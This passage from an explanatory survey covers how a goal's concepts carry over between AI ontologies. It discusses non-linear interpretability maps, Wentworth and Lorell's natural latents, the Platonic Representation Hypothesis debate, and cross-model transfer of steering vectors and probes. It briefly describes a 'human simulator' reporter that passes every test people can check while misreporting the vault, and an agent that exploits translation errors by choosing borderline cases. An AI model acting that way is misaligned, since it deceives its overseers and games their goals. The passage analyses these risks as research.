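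They found similar results for Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the models of 31 million and 70 million parameters. The maps aligned it almost perfectly with models of every size when their weights were random.

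These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task. A network with random weights doesn't, but its activations still contain nearly all the information in the input. A powerful map can compute the correct answer from them, then produce activations that make the network output it. The map itself carries out the algorithm, much as the human simulator carries out a person's reasoning instead of reporting the predictor's.

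A third algorithm for the four objects, which copies the whole first object into a variable, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for it, since further tests suggested that the activations contained the information.

The successful maps were also more than tables of memorised examples, because they worked on test examples that were not in the training data. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained none of the names from the training sentences. A map that captured the variable for who is giving should have worked for any pair of names, so the fitted map had captured something narrower.

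Training the network also made simpler maps accurate. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000, so the map's score provided no evidence of what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and its scores roughly followed the model's own performance. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, because if a map scores just as well on random weights, its score on the trained network can't show that training produced the concept.

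### What could justify a restriction

If researchers allow only linear maps, the theorem no longer applies. A linear map can't send each mixed pair of coordinates wherever is convenient, because a single matrix determines where all of them go. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information in linear form. If that is wrong for some variable, researchers will fail to find it even when the network uses it. The non-linear representation dilemma is that they must either accept this risk or allow non-linear maps, in which case any algorithm fits.

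One reason to favour linear maps is that most layers multiply activations by a matrix as one of their first steps, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. But a network can also use information that takes several layers to extract. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found language models representing the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle, but the day depends on the angle within that plane.

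Another possible reason is that the linear map's accuracy closely followed the Pythia model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that even they were doing part of the task. And the comparison requires knowing when the model has learned the concept. That is easy to check for a grammar task with a known answer, but researchers often hope to use the map to find out whether a model has a concept such as harm or honesty.

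The test with new names is stronger evidence because the map could fail it. But someone has to know the right answers to the new cases. For the sentences, the researchers know them because they wrote the algorithm. In the vault example, the human simulator would pass every test made of cases that people can judge, and nobody can label the cases that would expose it.

Researchers who used simpler probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues say that they never settled it. Some of them proposed weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Bayes's rule shows what such a policy does. For a direct translator D and a human simulator S,

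P(D | data) / P(S | data) = [P(data | D) / P(data | S)] × [P(D) / P(S)].

If both maps fit every label, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after training are the same as the odds before it. More labels of the same kind don't change this. If each map has a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, as programs do in AIXI, then a translator just 20 bits longer than the simulator starts with odds of about a million to one against it, and those odds stay the same. Gradient descent doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it also tends to find some solutions before others, and that tendency acts like a prior.

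A preference for simple maps can help in one problem and hurt in the other. With the language models, it discourages maps that carry out the algorithm themselves, because doing so takes several layers. In the vault problem, it can favour the reporter that does its own reasoning, because simulating a person may take fewer bits than translating from a very unfamiliar ontology. The preference helps only when the network's concepts are close enough to human ones for the right translation to be short. A researcher who relies on it needs some reason other than the map's accuracy to believe that the concepts are that close.

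## When a concept is guaranteed to carry over

The methods above start with two ontologies and look for a translation between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are certain to translate, whatever ontology comes next. With an answer, a scientist could check whether a concept will survive before anyone invents the theory that replaces hers. Roughly, their answer is that a concept carries over if people could work it out from more than one part of the world.

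### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice's model represents the old ontology, in which somebody has written a goal, and Bob's represents the new one. The two models agree on the joint distribution of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a latent variable, which the agent infers rather than observes, to explain why X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice's latent, Λ₀, may look nothing like Bob's, Λ₁.

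Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas in a closed container that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two regions of the gas, some distance apart. If the molecules in one region are moving fast, those in the other probably are too, so someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn about the second region by examining the first. Once she knows the temperature, the first region tells her almost nothing more about the second. The temperature therefore mediates between the regions. In symbols, a latent Λ is a mediator if, for each of its values λ,

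P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).

The temperature is also redundant, because each region contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate without the other. A latent is redundant if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, but many variables are only one of these. The detailed state of the first region is a mediator, since someone who already knows it learns nothing more about the second region by looking at the first again. It isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second region. Whether the gas is above 20°C is redundant but not a mediator. Two regions of a gas above 20°C might both be at 25°C or both at 80°C, so the temperature of one is still evidence about the temperature of the other.

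### Why the new latent determines the old one

Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator and R is a redundant variable with two values, hot and cold. For any value λ of Λ, let p be the probability that R is hot given λ. If one person examines the first region and another examines the second, they always agree about R because it is redundant. But given λ, the two regions are independent, so the probability that they agree is p² + (1 − p)². This equals 1 only if p is 0 or 1. So λ determines whether R is hot, which means R is a function of Λ. The same argument works when R has more than two values.

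This guarantees that Alice's latent Λ₀ carries over if it is natural. A natural latent is redundant, and Bob's latent Λ₁ is a mediator by assumption, so there is a function φ with Λ₀ = φ(Λ₁). A utility function U that depends only on Λ₀ then carries over as U ∘ φ. Because φ sends each of Bob's states to exactly one of Alice's, no state gets a blended value like the 0.503 in de Blanc's corridor.

The converse also holds. If Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, because each is itself a mediator. Her latent is then redundant by definition. So if Alice's latent is a mediator, it is a function of every latent Bob could use if and only if it is natural.

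The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator, because otherwise the latent could be a constant. A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out that a constant is a function of everything, so it would translate perfectly into any ontology but carry no information.

To transfer a goal, a designer only needs the concept in it to be redundant, provided that the new model's latent is a mediator, because any mediator determines every redundant variable. For example, whether the gas is above 20°C can carry over because it is redundant, even though it isn't a natural latent. Where a natural latent exists, every redundant variable is a function of it, so only functions of the natural latent can carry over in this way.

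Two latents that are both natural over the same observables are functions of each other. This only partly answers Quine, because the presence of a rabbit and the presence of a rabbit stage are also functions of each other, so they count as the same latent under the theorem.

### Two batches of coin flips

Few real variables meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by entropy, written H(R | X), which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about R that remain once X is known. A yes-or-no question at even odds has one bit. If at most ε_red bits about R remain given either observable alone, and mediation fails by at most ε_med bits (as a Kullback-Leibler divergence), then

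H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let R be whether at least half of the first batch came up heads. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always reveals the answer too, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits. (Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 is enough. The first batch determines R exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts.)

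If the average entropy of a yes-or-no question is 0.12 bits, the best guess is wrong in at most 6% of cases. This is because the entropy in bits is at least 2p, where p is the probability of the less likely answer, so the error rate is at most half the average entropy. It reaches 6% if 12% of cases are even bets and the rest are certain. The error rate is lower for Carol's coin, where someone who guesses heads whenever the bias is above ½ will be wrong for about 1.3% of coins drawn at random.

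The mistakes are concentrated among nearly fair coins. The guess is almost certainly right for a coin with a bias of 0.9 but no better than chance for a perfectly fair one. Wentworth and Lorell check their figure by noting that almost all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of ½. These make up about 6% of all coins and have roughly one bit of uncertainty each, which gives about 0.06 bits overall.

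### Average error and chosen cases

Suppose an agent's old goal was to supply coins that land mostly heads in their first 1,000 flips, and that it has translated this as "coins with a bias above ½". If coins with a higher bias cost more to make, the agent will supply coins with a bias of, say, 0.501. About 46% of these will fail, although the translation is wrong for only 1.3% of coins in general. The theorem still holds, because its bound is an average over the coins Carol might have been given, and the agent is choosing from a small part of that range.

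If a translation φ is wrong in a share ε of cases and an agent confines itself to a share s of them, φ may be wrong in as many as ε/s of the agent's cases. With ε at 6%, φ could be wrong about every plan that an agent picks as the best out of a hundred. This won't happen if φ's mistakes are unrelated to the features that make a plan attractive, but an agent that maximises U ∘ φ will favour plans that φ overrates. Suppose that one plan in a hundred is good, and that φ classifies all of these as good, along with 1% of the bad ones. It then misclassifies fewer than 1% of all plans, but about half of the plans it classifies as good are bad.

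More data lowers the average error but not the worst-case error. With batches of 100,000 flips, the average error over random coins would fall to about 0.13%, but the error for a fair coin would still be about 50%. A designer would get more protection from a bound that holds for every state the agent can bring about, or she could avoid goals with a sharp threshold. If the agent had valued the number of heads instead of a majority, a coin with a bias of 0.501 would be worth about 501 heads in 1,000 flips, give or take 16, and the agent would gain nothing by choosing borderline coins.

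### The temperature controller

The theorem suggests a solution for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, whose new quantum ontology might not contain the moving atoms that defined its goal. The observables have to be things that both ontologies describe, such as hour-long records X₁ and X₂ from two thermometers in different parts of the region. This rules out the positions and velocities of atoms. Someone could read the temperature from either record, and given the temperature, the remaining fluctuations in one don't help predict the other. If the quantum model predicts the same records with the same probabilities, any latent it uses to explain why they agree must determine the temperature, so the agent can keep pursuing its goal without finding the atoms.

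The guarantee covers the temperature that thermometers measure, which may not be the quantity the designer wrote down. In classical physics, the average kinetic energy of atoms is proportional to temperature. In quantum physics, atoms have some kinetic energy even at absolute zero, and in liquid helium at 1 kelvin they have several times as much as the classical formula gives. An agent meant to keep the helium at 1 kelvin, but still defining temperature by kinetic energy, would conclude that the helium was far too warm and keep trying to cool it. At room temperature, the two quantities agree well enough for most purposes, much as rest mass and relativistic mass do at low speeds.

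The agent's own actions can also undermine the conditions. The gas has a single temperature because it has been left to settle. If the agent heats one half to 40°C and chills the other to 0°C, the average is 20°C, but the two thermometers give different readings and the temperature is no longer redundant. So the conditions have to hold in the states that the agent's plans would produce, not only in gases as the designer usually finds them.

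### When the predictions differ

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but people usually replace a theory because the new one predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell showed in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), that natural latents can differ more than slightly even when the predictions differ only slightly.

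Suppose a cable carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the cable works and the output copies the input. Another is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in the message. For the first agent, the message is a natural latent, because it can be read at either end and explains everything the two ends have in common. For the second agent, the ends have nothing in common, so a constant is a natural latent. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but the message contains a million bits of information and the constant contains none.

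An agent needs little evidence to move from one view to the other. If the second agent finds that the first 50 bits of input and output match, it should think the cable is as likely to work as not. After 70 matches, the odds are about a million to one that it works. Some commenters on the post doubted that this was a flaw, since a short but decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up their subject. That seems fair as an account of learning, but it doesn't help an agent with a goal. Suppose the first agent had the goal of preserving "the message" and then learned that the cable was broken. There would now be two messages, one sent and one received, and the old goal wouldn't specify which to preserve.

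*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) offers a partial remedy. If an agent combines several models with different weights, and a latent stays approximately natural as the weights change, then the latent is approximately natural under each model. An agent unsure whether to accept classical or quantum physics could use this result to check whether temperature is approximately natural under both. But the check covers only the models in the mixture, so it guarantees nothing about a theory nobody has thought of yet. *Natural Latents* says in its discussion that another version of the theory, based on Solomonoff's method of weighting hypotheses by program length, does tolerate approximate agreement.

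### How the agents divide the world

Alice and Bob also have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. In an ideal gas, temperature affects how fast the molecules move but not where they are. If X₁ is the positions of all the molecules and X₂ is their velocities, nobody can work out the temperature from X₁, so temperature is no longer redundant. The only natural latent is then a constant, though the gas and the predictions about it haven't changed.

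The size of the pieces also matters. A die's bias is far closer to being a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls than over two single rolls, because one roll provides little evidence about the bias and 500 provide a lot. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way because their error bound grows with the number of observables.

Grouping would also help with the lamp whose box clicked with probability 0.51 at each step when lit and 0.49 when dark, though not with the silent lamp. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two recordings of 100,000 steps each, with the switch left alone. A lit lamp gives about 51,000 clicks per recording and a dark one about 49,000, with a typical variation of about 160. The lamp's state can be read from either recording with less than a one in a billion chance of error, so "lit" is almost perfectly redundant, which rules out the translation that swaps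 lit and dark.

The pieces can be separated in time instead of space. Some systems have a property that stays the same over a long period while everything else is thoroughly scrambled. That property is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. In a sealed, insulated box of gas, it would be the total energy.

### Shared concepts in a noisy world

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some quantity with certainty and are independent given that quantity. Suppose a shop sells black and white shoes in equal numbers, and sends the left shoe of each pair to one address and the right shoe to another. If the colours always match and the shoes have nothing else in common, colour is an exact natural latent. But if the shop chooses the right shoe's colour at random 1% of the time, neither recipient can be certain of the other shoe's colour, and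 colour is no longer exactly redundant.

*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this to two older measures. Gács and Körner's measure (1973) is the most information someone could work out with certainty from either variable alone. Wyner's (1975) is the least information a perfect mediator must contain. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much two variables tell us about each other, is never less than the first or more than the second. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. With 1% noise, the shoes still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but Gács and Körner's measure drops from one bit to zero. If the right shoe instead has the wrong colour 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits.

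A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates the minimum unavoidable error. It measures redundancy error slightly differently, as the information the second observable still gives about the latent once the first is known. For a perfect mediator, the redundancy errors in the two directions add up to the information in the latent minus the mutual information between the observables. For the shoes with 10% errors, the total is at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.17 bits in each direction if the error is shared equally. For two measurements that follow bell curves and are almost perfectly correlated, a perfect mediator leaves about half a bit in each direction. Allowing some mediation error reduces the larger of the errors to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower.

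The post concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept, but the difference can be too small to matter. The half bit also appears when two people estimate a die's bias from separate runs of equal length, since seeing the other's data would halve the variance of either person's estimate. For a thermometer accurate to 0.01 degrees, halving the variance would improve the accuracy to about 0.007 degrees, and few goals depend on that improvement. The number of bits a translation loses is therefore a poor guide to how much value it loses.

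Concepts with many components may be more vulnerable. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*, the overview of the same series, reports that the best shared concept keeps the components on which the two views are strongly correlated and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely, one at a time. If that also holds for distributions other than bell curves, a value with several parts might lose one part completely while the rest carry over well.

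### Finding the function

The theorem proves that φ exists but doesn't provide it. In a small model with labelled parts, φ is easy to compute: set the new model's latent to λ₁, generate an X₁ that the model predicts, and apply f₁. Every X₁ that λ₁ allows gives the same answer. In a trained network, a researcher would first have to find the numbers that make up Λ₁ and check that they form a mediator.

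A researcher might also not know which natural latents a model contains. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) describes a way to find them in principle, by resampling every variable at once, each from its probability distribution given the others. In the gas, this means giving each region a new state consistent with the other region. The positions and speeds of individual molecules change, but the temperature stays the same. Together, the resampled variables form an approximate natural latent about as good as any other. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests searching for the latent with the most information about each observable, which is probably computationally easier than checking mediation and redundancy directly.

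This part of the theory has had to be repaired. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that resampling approximately preserves redundancy, but in October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that it was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) gives a replacement proof that measures error differently. The mistake also invalidated a proof that any approximate natural latent with some random noise has a noise-free counterpart that is nearly as good. A new proof of that claim has since been announced. Neither failed proof affects the translation theorem, which covers only latents that can be computed from the observables. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* confirms the theorem's central step, that a mediator determines every redundant variable, with a separate algebraic proof.

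### What the vault's owner could use

The recipe for φ resembles the human simulator from the previous section, since both start from predicted observations. If a concept is redundant over the footage, the simulator and the direct translator give the same answers, so it doesn't matter which one the owner has. But whether the diamond is in the vault is not redundant over the footage, because a burglar can fake what the camera shows.

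The observables can be the results of tests that nobody runs, such as weighing the object on the pedestal and X-raying it. Whether it is a diamond is close to redundant over those two tests. Suppose the owner and the predictor agree on how likely each combination of results is before the predictor looks at any evidence. When the predictor then learns more, its latent settles whether the diamond is there without anyone running the tests. A commenter on *Natural Latents* describes this use of the theorem, but adds that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining. In reply, the authors warn that updates of this kind are likely to run into the problem with approximate agreement.

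Some things that people value exist in only one place. If a poet leaves a single handwritten copy of a poem, neither half of the page determines what is on the other, so the text isn't redundant over the halves. Once someone photocopies the page, the text becomes a natural latent over the two copies, although the poem is no better than before. A goal about the single copy isn't guaranteed to carry over, but it still may. The proof of necessity shows only that some permitted ontology would lose the concept, such as one whose latent is just the top half of the page, and the agent's new ontology may not be one of those.

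Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to arrive at natural latents without anyone requiring it. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel would benefit from keeping the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input would benefit from tracking what several inputs have in common. They offer this as an intuition, without proof. Someone replying in the discussion also cautions that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused.

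## Whether independently trained networks arrive at the same concepts

If many systems arrive at natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell expect, then two separately trained networks should learn much the same concepts, and a short translation should connect one network's concepts to the other's. Since 2024, researchers have argued over whether measurements on trained networks show this.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

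*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) claims that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, so a network trained only on images and one trained only on text should represent the scene more alike as they improve.

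Huh and colleagues mainly argue that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best of these, and networks in general tend towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised world in which every kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with events. In that world, certain networks that learn which observations occur close together in time end up with the same similarities between events, whether they are trained on pictures or words. Real observations don't correspond to events this neatly. For example, the researchers note that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write, but its meaning is very hard to convey in a photograph.

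"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more benchmark tasks were also more alike in how they represented images. It also compared language models with vision models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were similar. But the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

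### Two measures of agreement

That scale is neighbour overlap. For each item i, a researcher lists the k items whose vectors lie closest to it in model A, does the same in model B, and takes the share that the lists have in common. With N(i) for a list and n for the number of items,

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the similarities as well. The researcher subtracts each model's average vector, multiplies every pair of vectors together to get a table of similarities, K, and computes

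CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √(Σᵢⱼ K_A(i,j)² · Σᵢⱼ K_B(i,j)²).

It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, so rotating or rescaling a model's vectors makes no difference.

Suppose two models store four items as points on a plane:

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Carp | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Trout | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Fork | (10, 0) | (11, 0) |
| Spoon | (10, 1) | (11, 10) |

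In both models the carp and the trout are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the fork and the spoon. The overlap with k = 1 is therefore 1. But the carp is ten times as far from the fork as from the trout in model A, and only 1.1 times as far in model B. The CKA is 12,200 / √(10,001 × 24,641), or about 0.78.

Neither score means much with so few items. Randomly shuffling model B's four vectors among the items still gives an average CKA of 0.47. One shuffle in six gives exactly 0.78 again, and one in three gives an overlap of 1.

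### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that chance agreement of this kind grows with the size of the network. The CKA of two unrelated representations rises roughly with d/n, where d is the number of coordinates in each vector and n is the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 30-layer models is the highest of 900 scores.

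To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, a raw score s becomes

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, on 1,024 images with captions. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of overlap is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, however wide the network is. The models did not agree on the distances between close neighbours either. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which. They regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis,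 because models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the example of the fish and the cutlery shows.

### Larger sets of items

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. An image model can then match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while a language model can match its caption to one that names the same make of car, and these are usually different items. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means that more than 99% of the neighbours differ. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

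When Koepke and colleagues set k to one hundredth of the set's size, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. They also used 55 language models to test the claim that better language models align more closely with vision models. Recent models that score higher on reasoning benchmarks did not align better, although the trend partly continued on two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

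Short captions leave out most of what a picture contains, which could explain the disagreement. In a test with captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. On these photographs, the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances was 0.75 using only the three main directions in which each model's vectors vary, and 0.55 using all directions. The models do share some of the details, since within a single class of photographs, vision and language models still reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models.

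### Trees and stronger criteria

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected in September that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You and colleagues added a measure that is global and ignores distances. For each model they build the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and count the links that the two trees share. They also made versions of both measures that give a shared link the weight

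w = exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the link is twice as long in one model as in the other, τ = 1 gives it a weight of one half. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 1% already cuts the weight to 0.37.

After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with the models' ability, as neighbour overlap did. Both trends flattened as distances were required to match more closely. You et al. conclude that models converge on the relations between items, both near and far, and much less on the distances between them.

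However, the tree captures less global structure than it seems to. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the tree for the fish and the cutlery, two of the three links join the carp to the trout and the fork to the spoon, and only the third carries information about how the pairs relate. In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

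Shi and colleagues argue that these studies test criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion here, but Huh and colleagues supported it with neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. Enlarging the set while comparing the same number of neighbours also changes the criterion, because the tenth-nearest neighbour, for example, is then much closer. Shi and colleagues saw the overlap fall from 0.091 to 0.0085 as they went from 256 images to 16,384, and they attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to this change of scale. This explains the fall, but a model of images and a model of text still differ about close neighbours. Copies of one small language model trained from different random starting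 points lost hardly any overlap as the set grew.

Their sharpest criticism concerns calibration. They measured how the size of a language model correlates, by rank, with its CKA score against 17 vision models:

| Family of language models | Size trend before calibration | Size trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

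The reversal on LLaMA-1 can arise because the chance threshold is set by whichever layer scores highest by chance. For example, if a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.20 and a larger one scores 0.45 against 0.35, the raw score rises but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to about 0.15. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

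This verdict is fair, and it does not strongly support either side. The test includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trend in neighbour overlap, which the other studies largely accept on small sets, is also less secure than it seemed. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, normalising the vectors differently changed that trend from 0.84 to −0.92. Most of the models in the dispute date from 2022 and 2023 and are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

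### Why more data may not bring agreement

Shi and colleagues also show how two networks can learn the same task perfectly and still represent its inputs differently. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector h(x) and multiplies it by a matrix W to get its answer. For any invertible matrix V, a second network that uses Vh(x) and WV⁻¹ gives the same answers, because V⁻¹V cancels. Performance on the task therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, however many examples there are, even though V may stretch the distances between vectors and change which items are neighbours.

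Shi and colleagues tested this on linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA with any finite amount of data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. The penalty favours one version of the representation, so the agreement comes from the training method rather than the data. In larger image networks trained on the larger of two datasets, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the prediction the researchers had recorded in advance.

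Agreement between networks also would not show that they had found categories that exist in the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often design systems to mimic human reasoning, and that this alone could make the systems alike. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations share structure across kinds of data but calls the Platonic interpretation of that structure unmotivated.

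### Carrying a concept over with a fitted map

A similarity score compares two models but doesn't translate concepts between them. A designer who has found a concept in one model needs a map φ to translate it into the other. Several groups have fitted such maps, usually to transfer a probe or a steering vector. A steering vector v is a concept direction that researchers add to a network's activations to strengthen the concept in its output, or subtract to weaken it.

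Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, report that steering vectors transferred from one language model to another can steer models in both the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. They transferred the vectors with a single matrix, A. Every language model has a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), which it uses to turn its final activations into text. Lee and colleagues fitted A by least squares to map the first model's vectors for 100,000 tokens to the second model's, which can have a different length. To steer the second model with a vector v from the first, they added αAv to its activations, where α sets the strength. In one test, they subtracted a transferred toxicity vector while GPT-2 models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, and an automatic rater scored the results.

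The method has clear limits. Lee and colleagues made each transfer between models of the same family, which share a set of tokens and, they assume, much of their training data. The arrangement of the tokens differed considerably between Gemma 2 models. Some larger Llama 3 models use separate vectors for input and output tokens, and only the output vectors matched those of other models in the family.

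In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used about a thousand conversations to fit maps between the activations of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, covering all 42 ordered pairs. Their method, MATCHA, also learns which layers correspond. For models of similar size, it scored 0.833 on one test of whether the mapped activations retrieve the right match, against 0.727 for the best baseline, which pairs layers by relative depth. On another test, MATCHA's lead was only 0.455 to 0.449. An existing method that infers soft matches between layers and features scored 0.030 on the first test. MATCHA did worse on every retrieval measure when each layer was restricted to a single counterpart, so what one model computes in one layer may be spread over several in another.

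They then transferred a probe that detects when a model is giving a false answer, and report that MATCHA transferred it better than every baseline on four datasets. Of these results, this is the closest to transferring a concept of truth, but the probe may simply have learned to recognise hard questions. Some questions are hard for most models, so such a probe would transfer well without detecting anything about what either model knows. MATCHA's map also contains a small neural network, which again raises the possibility that a flexible map produces part of the result itself. Fitting the same map to an untrained source model would show how large that part is.

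Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) address this worry in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* by keeping the concept out of the data used to fit the map. They took 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one harmless and the other violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe. They averaged the differences between a language model's activations for the two prompts to get a direction from unsafe to safe. They then fitted a map from the language model to an image or video generator, using only harmless prompts, and used the map to transfer the direction to the generator. They report that the transferred direction suppressed unsafe pictures about as well as directions learned from unsafe examples in the generator itself, with a similar effect on picture quality.

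If harmless prompts never varied along that direction, the fit would contain no information about how to map it. The result therefore suggests that the direction consists largely of features that also vary in harmless text. Poppi and colleagues apply the direction in the text encoder that processes the image generator's prompts, so the step from text to images is smaller than it sounds. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, that encoder is a model from the Qwen family.

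### What agreement can support about values

These experiments make it plausible that a fairly simple map can connect the broad, common categories of models trained on similar data. That is somewhat encouraging for a designer who relies on a preference for simple translations. The case is weaker for systems trained on narrow tasks, which Huh and colleagues say might not converge.

A direction only ranks cases from less toxic to more toxic. A goal also needs a threshold for deciding whether a particular remark is toxic, and the fitted map doesn't supply one that people would endorse. In the steering experiments, the researchers choose the strength α themselves.

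Small errors in the direction also matter most near the threshold. Suppose a transferred direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the correct one, an angle of about 26 degrees. If cases are spread evenly in all directions around the point where the two borders cross, about 14% of them (26/180) will be classified differently. With a cosine of 0.99, the share is still 4.5%. It could be much higher among cases that an agent picks for itself, as it was with Carol's coins.

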